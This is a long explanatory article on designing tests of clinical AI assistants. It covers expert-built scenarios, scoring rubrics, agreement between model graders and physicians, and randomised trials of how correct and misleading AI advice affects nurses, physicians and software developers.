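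The odds of recognising sepsis were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 13.8. If novices recognised sepsis 25% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that experts recognised it about 46% of the time, with an interval from 14% to 82%. The interval for the odds ratio includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the study did not establish that the scenarios separate experts from novices. Militello nevertheless takes the result as evidence that experienced physicians were more likely to recognise sepsis, which may well be true.

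The study was too small to reliably detect a real difference between 25% and 46%. An 80% chance of detecting one would require almost 80 independent judgements from each group. Geis and colleagues had 18 from each, and these were not fully independent because every physician supplied three.

Geis and colleagues found that physicians who recognised sepsis also tended to manage the patient better. Each extra point on a global rating of how well they followed life-support guidelines multiplied the odds of recognition by 11.3 (interval 3.1 to 41.4). For a global rating of early sepsis care, the odds ratio was 4.1 (interval 1.7 to 10.0). The intervals for the two checklist scores included 1. This is weak evidence that the scenarios measure expertise, because a physician who recognises sepsis will naturally treat it. Geis and colleagues call their evidence incomplete but sufficient to justify using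 the simulations to train novices. A test used to decide whether a hospital should use an assistant needs stronger evidence.

One advantage of the low recognition rate is that it left physicians plenty of room to do better, unlike with the tourniquets. But before using scenarios this difficult in a test, the builders should ask the experts who missed sepsis what they were thinking. Some may have followed the wrong reading, as the scenario's designers intended, while others may have been unable to make out a cue on the mannequin.

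Approval from experts can't replace this kind of comparison. In *Construction and validation of a scenario for recognizing sepsis by nursing students* (Nogueira and Magro, 2023), expert judges reviewed a simulated case, which received the highest possible score for content validity. The judges also found some unclear wording, which is a good reason to ask them. But their agreement doesn't show whether a skilled student would do better on the case than a weak one.

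### Evidence from situational judgement tests

Employers used tests of this general kind long before anyone built them for AI assistants. Whetzel and McDaniel trace the idea to an 1873 US civil service exam, which asked candidates for a trademark post what they would do about a bank that wanted protection for a device on its notes. *Situational Judgment Tests* (McDaniel and Whetzel, 2005), a workshop for people who write such tests, has participants collect critical incidents, turn them into descriptions of situations and then write possible responses.

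Studying the job first seems to produce a better test. *Use of situational judgment tests to predict job performance* (McDaniel, Morgeson and colleagues, 2001) pooled 102 correlations from studies of 10,640 people. Tests based on a job analysis, a systematic study of what the job involves, had an average correlation of 0.38 with job performance, compared with 0.29 for other tests. This useful improvement is some of the best evidence available for building scenarios from real work.

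The result does not show that job analysis caused the improvement, because the comparison is between different tests for different jobs, and employers who pay for a job analysis may take more care over everything else. Tests based on job analysis also correlated more strongly with general mental ability (0.50 against 0.38). McDaniel and colleagues put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.32, so the extra 0.12 could account for roughly 0.04 of the 0.09 advantage (0.12 × 0.32). A job analysis also need not involve long interviews about difficult cases, so the result supports cognitive task analysis only indirectly.

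Most of the studies tested people who already had the job, and in those the average correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.35. It was 0.18 in the few studies that gave the test first and measured performance later. Whetzel and Reeder (2016) note in *Why Some Situational Judgment Tests Fail To Predict Job Performance* that these tests occasionally fail to predict performance despite much effort to follow the published recipes.

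Two scenarios written from the same account are not interchangeable. Whetzel and McDaniel describe a study of people who failed a medical school entrance test and then took another version of it. Their scores on the two versions correlated 0.56 when the writers based each pair of questions on the same incident, 0.68 when they changed little more than the wording, and 0.34 when they assigned questions to the versions at random. If nurses did one scenario with the dashboard and the other without it, any difference in their scores might come from the scenarios, so it is better to give the same scenario to different nurses, some with the dashboard and some without.

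People often don't need to read the situation to answer a test question about it. *Situational Judgment Tests* (Lievens and Motowidlo, 2015) describes an experiment by Krumm and colleagues, who removed the descriptions from a test of teamwork and left only the possible responses. For 71% of the questions, this made no difference to how many people answered correctly, and the average total score differed by only about 3 points out of 30. Sullivan and colleagues report that this share was as low as 43% in other versions of the experiment, and the descriptions mattered more when the questions tested knowledge of a particular job.

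The builders of the dashboard test can try the same thing by giving some nurses the final question and the dashboard's output without any charts, then counting how many choose the right patient. If those nurses do nearly as well as the ones who had the charts, people can pass without noticing the heart rate, and the scenario needs more work.

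## Setting the standard by which answers are scored

At three o'clock in the dashboard test, the nurse has eight patients and time to visit one. The test's builders have to decide in advance which choices count as good, and how they decide matters most when good nurses disagree. They can name a single right answer, accept any choice a fair share of experts would make, score answers against a rubric, or go by what happened to the real patient.

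### Single answers, panels and rubrics

A single right answer is easy to mark and works well for something like a drug dose calculated from a patient's weight, but it works badly for questions of judgement. Suppose ten experienced nurses read the charts, and six go first to the man with the bowel operation while four go to a woman whose blood pressure is drifting down. If only the man counts as correct, the test marks four of the ten nurses wrong. Disagreement on this scale is common. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) cites a study in which physicians' scores for a final diagnosis matched exactly only 52.6% of the time.

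The builders could instead accept any choice that at least three of the ten nurses made, or give credit in proportion to the number of nurses who made each choice, with full marks for choosing the man and two thirds (4 ÷ 6) for choosing the woman. Either way, a mistake also earns credit if enough of the panel make it. The panel should therefore judge the case without the dashboard, because if four of them saw the "low risk" label and believed it, trusting the label would become an acceptable answer.

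A rubric splits the answer into parts, so experts can disagree about one part and keep the rest. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful content, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. If nobody reconciles the experts' opinions, the rubric can contain contradictory criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and found criteria that gave 7 points for advice to stop a medication and deducted 10 for the same advice. An answer that gave this advice therefore lost three points overall, although no physician had decided on that penalty.

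An expert can also give one verdict on the whole piece of work. In FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that the company Cognition launched in October 2026, the standard is whether a project's maintainer would merge the AI-written change. A maintainer can turn down a change for one serious flaw, however good the rest is. A senior nurse could judge an answer by whether they would leave a nurse who gave it in charge of the ward for the next hour. The verdict alone doesn't show what went wrong, so it works best alongside a rubric.

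### Why a known outcome can punish a sound decision

Scoring answers by what happened to the patient avoids the experts' disagreement, but it can give a higher score to the nurse who makes worse decisions. Suppose 100 patients have the same chart as the man at three o'clock, and 30 of them get seriously worse. Visiting is the right decision for all 100, because a needless visit does far less harm than a missed deterioration. But scoring by outcome marks a nurse who visits every patient wrong 70 times, and a nurse who visits none wrong only 30 times.

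Outcomes also depend on what the staff did, and an early call to the surgeon can work so well that it looks unnecessary.

Knowledge of how a case ended can get into a rubric too. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on AI support for hospital decisions, a model with access to each case's outcome wrote the criteria. A few criteria referred to a later event, so an answer that was reasonable given what was known at the time could lose points. If the surgeon found at six o'clock that the man's bowel was leaking, the builders might want to add "suspects a leak" to the rubric. But the three o'clock chart shows only that something is wrong, and a nurse who sees that and goes to check on him has done enough.

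Outcomes are still useful across many cases. If only 1 in 1,000 such patients got worse, the panel would need to reconsider its insistence on visiting them.

### Who should write the criteria

Experts, users and language models write different criteria for the same task. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) compared criteria from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people who had used a dietitian or a tutor, and five language models. Each wrote criteria for three requests in one field, such as dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease, then revised them after seeing three AI answers to each request.

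The experts' criteria included facts that were not in the requests. For a question about breakfast, one dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and for protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient listed. One model's criterion required "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars. A marker can check a cereal against the dietitian's numbers, but has to decide how much detail is enough to meet the model's criterion. In general, lay users cared most about plain language and layout, and the models' criteria largely restated the request.

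Seeing faults in the answers led people to add criteria. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them, and the models had not flagged either. People also began to base their criteria on what the answers contained. The dietitians had written no criteria about understandable wording beforehand, but afterwards they averaged 4.2 each. Their criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The models mostly described features that the answers already had, and the three groups' criteria became more similar.

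Experts' and models' criteria sometimes contradicted each other. When a student needed a hint, one teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step. A model's criterion called for a breakdown of the later steps as well, so a rubric based on it would penalise good teaching.

The groups were small, and the models dated from 2024 and had minimal instructions. Later work suggests that models do better when they start from expert material. Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 search Japanese sources and draft local versions of HealthBench's criteria. Specialists adopted its proposals for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. The model tended to add conditions, while the physicians did the cutting, splitting and reweighting. A few of its errors were hard to spot, such as naming a Japanese institution for a service that doesn't exist in Japan.

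Criteria from excellent experts can also be wrong for the place where people apply them. In one chest-pain case, a criterion asked for Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues found that none of 54 AI answers met the criterion when it was only translated into Japanese, but 48 met it once it asked for Japan's number, 119. The ranking of the 18 models hardly changed between the two versions of the benchmark, so nobody would have noticed such faults from the rankings. Criteria also need adjusting between hospitals that have different rules for calling a surgeon.

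For the dashboard test, the nurses should write their criteria from the charts before they see any of the assistant's output, and the builders should save that version. The nurses can then look at some output and add criteria, each marked as late so the builders can ask whether it describes good nursing or just the answers the nurses saw.

### What the work asks of experts

Experts find it harder to write criteria than to tell a story about a patient. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team recruited 18 teaching experts to type replies to a simulated lecturer, and collected more than 130 conversations. One expert could do only two or three at a sitting because the questions kept repeating.

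The team also held three 90-minute workshops, with two experts in each, to improve the criteria for a model grader, an AI model that marks answers. Several experts lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. They could not change a criterion and immediately see how the grader's score changed, so they mostly made minor edits. When the team later asked experts to mark the chatbot's answers, the work was so tedious that the developers took it over.

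The developers then took mostly perfect scores on a criterion as a sign that it might not matter, and tried another. This makes sense for comparing two chatbots, but it would be risky in a safety test. Nearly every nurse will pass an item such as "does not give a drug the patient is allergic to", but the builders still need to know if any nurse fails it.

Some experts worried about how their knowledge would be used. One half-seriously accused the simulator of trying to take their job and said, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks." Experts said they trusted the project because colleagues at their own university ran it, and that they would have been less comfortable helping a company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that state whether contributions will go into training, evaluation or a released product. Nurses should be told this too, especially when a vendor is paying for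 the test.

The study covered one team at one university, so it can't show how common these problems are. Even so, the experts' suggestions would be easy to adopt. They suggested sending out the draft criteria beforehand and letting people see how the score changes when they edit a criterion.

### An omission that only an expert would mark

An answer can be true in every sentence and still leave out what matters. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a family of benchmarks of professional work, includes a tax case about Anna, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly replied that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gain.

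The rule requires her to have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent did not mention that she could lose the tax break if the sale were delayed past August 2027. In five attempts, OpenAI's Astra never identified the deadline, while Anthropic's Opus identified it every time.

If the reference answer were "either date qualifies", the agent would get full marks despite omitting the deadline. A fact-checker would find no error, and Anna would have no reason to ask about a deadline. The agent loses points for the omission only if someone who knows how tax advice goes wrong has included the deadline in the standard. Interviewers can find such items by asking experts what a novice would have missed.

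Putting the deadline in the rubric may not be enough to fail an answer that omits it. In Surge AI's benchmark, an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, so with 20 or more criteria, an agent could omit only the deadline and still pass. Passing is hard, since the best model passed in 10.8% of attempts, but the rule treats a missed deadline like any other missed criterion.

### From a cue to a rubric item

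The cue from the invented interview with the surgical nurse was a heart rate that keeps climbing after pain relief has worked. A first attempt at a rubric item might be "recognises that the patient is deteriorating", but two markers could easily disagree about what counts as recognising. "Notes that the heart rate has risen from 92 to 104" is easy to mark, but a nurse could note the rise, put it down to pain and move on.

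It is better to score the decision, which here is "reassesses the man with the bowel operation within 15 minutes". The builders can record the nurse's reason without giving points for it, because an experienced nurse may respond to a cue without being able to name it. In the companion case, where the heart rate falls, the scored decision is "leaves him until the next routine check".

Now suppose the test asks for a plan for all eight patients, and the builders give every patient equal weight.

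| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Goes to reassess the man with the bowel operation within 15 minutes | 5 |
| Sets a safe time for the next check on each of the other seven patients | 35 (5 each) |
| States which changes would be a reason to call a doctor | 5 |
| Lists when pain relief is next due | 5 |

A nurse who believes the "low risk" label plans to see the man at six o'clock and gets everything else right. The score is

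$$1 - \frac{5}{50} = 0.90$$

or 90%. A nurse who goes straight to the man but forgets to list the pain relief also scores 90%.

Real rubrics are often more forgiving than this. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks of AI agents. On average, an answer that failed only the essential item with the fewest points would keep 95% of the score. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where items' rankings by importance and by points could be compared, the less essential items tended to carry more points. However, GPT-5.5 played the panel of experts that decided which items were essential, so the result partly reflects one model's opinion.

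The builders should fail any plan that misses the critical item, whatever its total score, and report how often nurses missed it. They should use this rule only for items on which almost all of the panel agree, because otherwise one disputed judgement could decide the whole result. Adding points to the critical item would be clumsier, because it would have to be worth more than 45 points, over nine times as much as any other patient, to bring the dangerous plan below 50%.

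Breaking results down by importance can also show differences that a total score doesn't. Ismail and colleagues gave three AI models five hard clinical cases and weighted the scoring criteria from 1 to 5. The models met 80–90% of the least important criteria but only 32–42% of the most important. The least important group had only ten criteria, and the researchers had kept only cases on which the models did badly, so the gap may be smaller in other tests.

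None of this helps if the rubric omits a danger. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted one medical error at a time in AI answers and compared the scores before and after. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score. On all three benchmarks they tested, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the altered one. With ties counted as half a win, the original answer won 60% of comparisons under HealthBench's rubrics, against 50% expected by chance. Clinicians agreed that wrong doses could change a patient's care, yet these were among the errors the rubrics caught least often.

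The newer HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research, did little better than chance. It averages about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for the HealthBench questions in the study. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on it even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access. This suggests that the model covers the points physicians thought to list, but it is weak evidence that its answers are free of dangerous errors.

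Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim against web searches. This caught most of the planted errors that had left the score unchanged, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, some of which may have contained real errors. For a test of a few dozen scenarios, a clinician can read each written answer in full and note anything harmful that the rubric doesn't mention.

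### How well physicians and model graders agree

A computer can mark the answer if the nurse only has to pick a patient, but written answers need a marker's judgement, and physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements of whether an answer met a criterion and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so replacing the harshest markers would do little to reduce disagreement.

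Missing context and ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, enough to raise a 20% rate to about 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the builders can reduce it. When a panel splits over a scenario, they should first check whether the charts lack information the nurses needed.

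OpenAI compared the verdicts of its HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, with those of physicians using macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal importance. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which means it agreed with the physicians roughly as well as they agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, repeated the check in October 2026 and got 0.707.

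Both figures come from 34 criteria that many conversations share. About 85% of the HealthBench criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied to the Overviews each belonged to a single conversation, so we can learn little from the figures about most of the marking.

Hisada and colleagues tested graders on criteria specific to each case. Two physicians marking independently agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51, lower than the agreement on cues in the study of neonatal nurses. The team then settled the disagreements and compared nine configurations of current models with the settled verdicts. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B. One physician measured against the other had an F1 score of 0.756.

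The best models seem to mark about as well as one physician. Their agreement rates can't be compared directly with the physicians', because the models were compared with the settled verdicts and the physicians with each other. When two physicians disagree about a yes-or-no question, the settled verdict must match one of them. The average physician therefore matched it in the 75.6% of cases where both agreed plus half of the other 24.4%, or about 88%. This estimate somewhat favours the physicians, because their own marks helped to set the standard.

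Other recent results are similar or higher. On the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026), a model grader averaged 0.826 against two groups of physicians over 82,500 decisions. Ismail and colleagues report that their three graders matched the expert on 93–95% of verdicts, but that figure is not corrected for chance. The expert also reconsidered any verdict that at least two of the graders disputed, which may have raised the figure.

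A grader of this quality can be used to compare average scores over hundreds of answers, as long as its mistakes don't favour one side, but it shouldn't mark an item that can fail a nurse outright. If it misjudged that item 15% of the time, it would wrongly fail about 15 of every 100 nurses who had made the right decision. For such items, two clinicians should mark each written answer separately, without knowing whether the nurse had the dashboard, and a third should settle any disagreement.

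## Testing the worker and the assistant together

A joint test of nurses and the dashboard should measure whether they choose the right patient more often with it than without it, and how its mistakes affect their choices. Many published trials measure only one of these, because they leave out either workers without an assistant or cases where the assistant's advice is wrong.

### Setting up the comparison

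Suppose the builders have 40 nurses and 12 scenarios, each with eight patients and one decision about whom to visit. They randomly assign 20 nurses to work with the dashboard and 20 to work without it. If the nurses chose for themselves, the ones who like new technology might all choose the dashboard, and any difference between the groups could come from the nurses rather than the dashboard.

For the nurses with the dashboard, the builders vary what it shows about one key patient in each scenario. Each nurse sees the good version in four scenarios, the middling version in four and the misleading version in four. The builders rotate the versions so that each scenario appears about equally often with each version. The other seven patients always have correct labels, so only 4 of the 96 labels a nurse sees are misleading, and the nurse has little reason to stop relying on the dashboard.

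The results should give separate figures for the share of right decisions nurses make without the dashboard, with good output, with middling output and with misleading output. All the nurses judge the same patients, so harder cases can't explain a difference between the figures. The builders should also count false reassurances and false alarms separately, because they cause very different harm.

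Having each nurse judge a case alone and then again with the assistant requires fewer nurses, but a second look can improve a diagnosis by itself. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice in one day, before and after help from a model. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reread mammograms with AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings and their classification in 9.7%, and on the whole they became more confident. The paper acknowledges that this increase can't be attributed to the AI, because no group reread the images without it.

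### An early example from colorectal screening

Well before language models, researchers were testing decision aids with the people who would use them. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a series of studies on screening for colorectal cancer. Investigators first spent two days at each of four sites, watching primary care providers discuss screening with patients. Based on what they learned, they designed a single screen showing everything relevant to a patient's screening and evaluated the idea in a simulation. A second study used cognitive task analysis interviews to find out what information experienced providers needed and how they made decisions, and the findings guided a more detailed design. In the same line of work, Saleem, Haggstrom and colleagues (2011) evaluated a new version of an existing reminder in *Redesign of a computerized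 clinical reminder for colorectal cancer screening*.

*Healthcare information systems* notes that US screening rates stayed well short of a national target of 80%, even though screening seems suited to simple reminders. It describes an app that Militello and colleagues designed to help with difficult screening decisions and to work with the Veterans Health Administration's patient records. In a 2017 evaluation, they gave primary care clinicians mock records of challenging patients and asked what screening each patient needed. Clinicians were faster and more accurate with the app, and reported less mental effort.

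This is close to the kind of test the dashboard needs, since it measured clinicians' judgements on hard cases with and without the tool. However, if the same interviews shape both a tool and its test, the test will contain the difficulties the designers already knew about. The app also gathered information rather than recommending a decision, so its evaluation provides little evidence about what clinicians do when a tool gives bad advice.

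### The nursing experiment

Bad advice is central to Joint Activity Testing, a method that Morey, Rayo and Woods have been developing since 2020. It measures how well people perform with a machine across a range of difficult cases in which the machine does well, moderately or badly.

In their largest experiment, published in 2025, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases, with a display of each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Participants worked under four conditions: with no AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI annotations marking the relevant data, and with both. They rated their concern for each patient on a ten-point scale. Good judgement meant high concern for patients who turned out to be emergencies and low concern for the rest.

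The measure of the AI's effect takes some explaining. It divides the change in concern by the gap that participants made between the two kinds of patient when they had no AI:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{change in concern, counted as positive if towards the right answer}}{\text{unaided concern for emergencies} - \text{unaided concern for other patients}}$$

Suppose unaided nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. If a good prediction raises concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 8.8, the effect is 1.8 ÷ 3, or 60% better. If a misleading prediction lowers it from 7 to 3.7, the effect is 3.3 ÷ 3, or 110% worse. A loss of more than 100% means nurses were less worried about an emergency patient than unaided nurses would be about a patient who was fine.

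Participants' judgement was 53–67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. AI Frontiers reports that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even though the annotations pointed to data that could contradict a bad prediction. Annotations alone had effects similar to those of the predictions, but weaker. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that the annotations were "roundly overwhelmed by the presence of that indicator".

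The experiment is unusually good evidence because of its size. The team's earlier tests mostly had 20 to 30 participants. But licensed nurses made up less than 3% of the sample, and most of the students were undergraduates. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but that can't make up for having so few experienced people. Ten cases are also a small sample of patients. Participants only rated their concern, whereas a nurse on a ward can look at the patient and might discover the error that way.

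The AI in the experiment gave a risk score but couldn't hold a conversation. A nurse could ask a chatbot why it rated a patient as stable, and the reply might expose a mistake or defend it convincingly. The experiment can't show which is more common.

### What an average hides

Suppose the dashboard improves judgement by 60% when it is right and worsens it by 110% when it is misleading. Both figures are within the ranges from the nursing experiment. If a share $p$ of cases are misleading, the average effect is

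$$0.60(1-p) - 1.10p = 0.60 - 1.70p$$

This stays positive until $p$ reaches 0.60 ÷ 1.70, or about 35%, so a dashboard could mislead nurses about one patient in three and still improve their judgement on average.

At the rates supposed earlier, 1,000 labels include 100 false alarms and 5 false reassurances, so about 10% are misleading. The average improvement would be 42%, which would look excellent, but readers would learn nothing from it about the five patients wrongly labeled safe on the dashboard.

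The break-even share of 35% also assumes that every case is equally important. If the hospital weights the loss in a misleading case ten times as heavily as the gain in a good one, the share falls to about 5%. Both figures are based on the most correct and most misleading predictions. Much of a real dashboard's output would fall in between, so neither figure is a safety limit.

The raw average from a test is even less useful, because the builders deliberately include more misleading cases than the ward would produce. To estimate the overall effect, they should multiply the result for each kind of case by its share of the ward's cases, then add these figures together. They should publish the separate results alongside the estimate so that a hospital with a different mix of patients can calculate its own.

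### Students and physicians with language models

Written explanations from a language model can mislead people too. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements. They randomly divided the students into three equal groups. One group got no explanations, one got correct AI explanations and one got plausible but wrong ones.

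According to a news report on the trial by Solan (2026), in *Study*, students answered 21% of the questions correctly with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Confidence rose from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale with either kind of explanation. Among students given misleading explanations, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% among students given no explanation.

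The unaided students were probably close to guessing. If each question had five options, guessing would get 20% right, and 25% of the wrong answers would fall on any one wrong option. The students' results match both figures almost exactly. The trial therefore shows how a convincing explanation affects people who know too little to challenge it. Oddly, the students readily followed the wrong explanations but gained almost nothing from the right ones. Perhaps the wrong ones pointed more clearly to a single option.

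An editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, contrasts the trial with a study that followed 372 senior students using AI under supervision for 12 months. In that study, students who engaged more with AI tended to have better AI literacy, and those with better AI literacy tended to have better critical thinking. Supervision may well help, but these students rated themselves, and more confident students would probably rate themselves higher. In Hayden, Blanco and colleagues' *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), students did not appear to reliably tell when AI was helping or hurting them, so self-ratings may be a poor guide.

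Bad advice can mislead even physicians, who have much more knowledge to check it against. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training in using AI. All could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the loss fell entirely on the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points per case.

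Physicians could ignore the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group used it. The trial is good evidence that wrong advice is worse than right advice. It can't show how the physicians given wrong advice would have done without any, because the comparison group had error-free advice.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, published in 2024, that had the opposite gap. Researchers gave 50 physicians up to six cases, with or without a language model in addition to their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had the model had good advice available but gained little from it. Some may have ignored the advice when it was right, or losses from following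 wrong advice may have cancelled out gains from following right advice. A single average can't distinguish between these explanations, and they call for different remedies.

A worker and an assistant can do better together than either does alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students with a model did better than both unaided students and the model alone. This result seems uncommon. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, found that physician-AI teams did no better than medical AI alone.

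### Whether experience protects people

Morey, Rayo and Woods say that neither a nurse's years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts whether the nurse will recover from the dashboard's errors. By contrast, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia University paper, reports that resilience to bad AI advice increased with clinical experience. Explanations from a language model improved lay people's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was bad.

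*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites a study of 223 physicians and nurses who assessed wounds with AI advice. Correct advice raised the odds of a right decision about tenfold. Incorrect advice lowered accuracy, but participants with more work experience were less susceptible to it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammography experiment that shows most clearly how far experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

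| Radiologists' experience | Correct without a wrong suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced radiologists still lost almost half their accuracy. The dashboard's builders should test both new and experienced nurses and report their results separately, because a test on one group may not show how the other would perform.

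### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The trial used 246 real tasks that sixteen experienced developers listed from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After a developer had described a task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI for it. This order prevented developers from defining easier tasks whenever they could use AI.

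The trial measured the percentage change in the time a task took:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}} - 1$$

A positive value means AI slowed people down. The result was +19%, so a task that would take two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes when developers could use it. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

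A hospital that asks nurses whether the dashboard helps them could be just as wrong. Surveys are still useful because they are cheap and cover many people. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. METR's own staff, who know the earlier result, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

The 19% slowdown applies to the AI tools of early 2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. In a second trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Another 47 developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

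METR believes the real gains were larger, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30–50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruiting harder. Some of this may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

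The dashboard's builders can avoid part of this problem by choosing the scenarios themselves, so no nurse can hold back the hard ones. They should also run the test before the dashboard becomes routine. Nurses who have relied on it for a year may be out of practice at working without it, which would make the dashboard look more helpful than it is.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant used AI. Each had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. A hospital could use this design to choose between two versions of a dashboard, but not to find out whether nurses would do better without either.

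### Whether joint tests cost too much

The design with 40 nurses would take about 80 hours of their time if each session lasted two hours. That is little more than the 74 hours of interviews it might take to collect 60 incident accounts. The test would produce 80 decisions made with misleading output and 240 made without the dashboard. If unaided nurses were right 80% of the time and misled nurses 60%, a test of this size would usually detect the difference, provided that individual nurses did not vary too much. If misled nurses were right 70% of the time, the test would miss the difference more often than not, so a small test that found no difference would not rule out a moderate danger.

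Costs may rise as assistants improve because, as METR points out, the time people need to complete tasks without AI will keep growing relative to the time they need with it. However, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* argues that scenarios written by language models make large simulation studies affordable. These scenarios save on writing, but the nurses still have to take the test, and a machine-written patient may lack the cues that the interviews were meant to find.

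An even cheaper option is to calculate the result instead of measuring it. Tajima simulates nurses' error rates by multiplying how often people follow an AI by how often it is wrong. In this model, a novice on a complex task needs an AI that is at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%. But Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative, and estimated how accuracy affects reliance from experiments in which lay people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. The calculation also assumes that people follow wrong advice as often as right advice, and one of the main purposes of a joint test is to find out whether nurses do.

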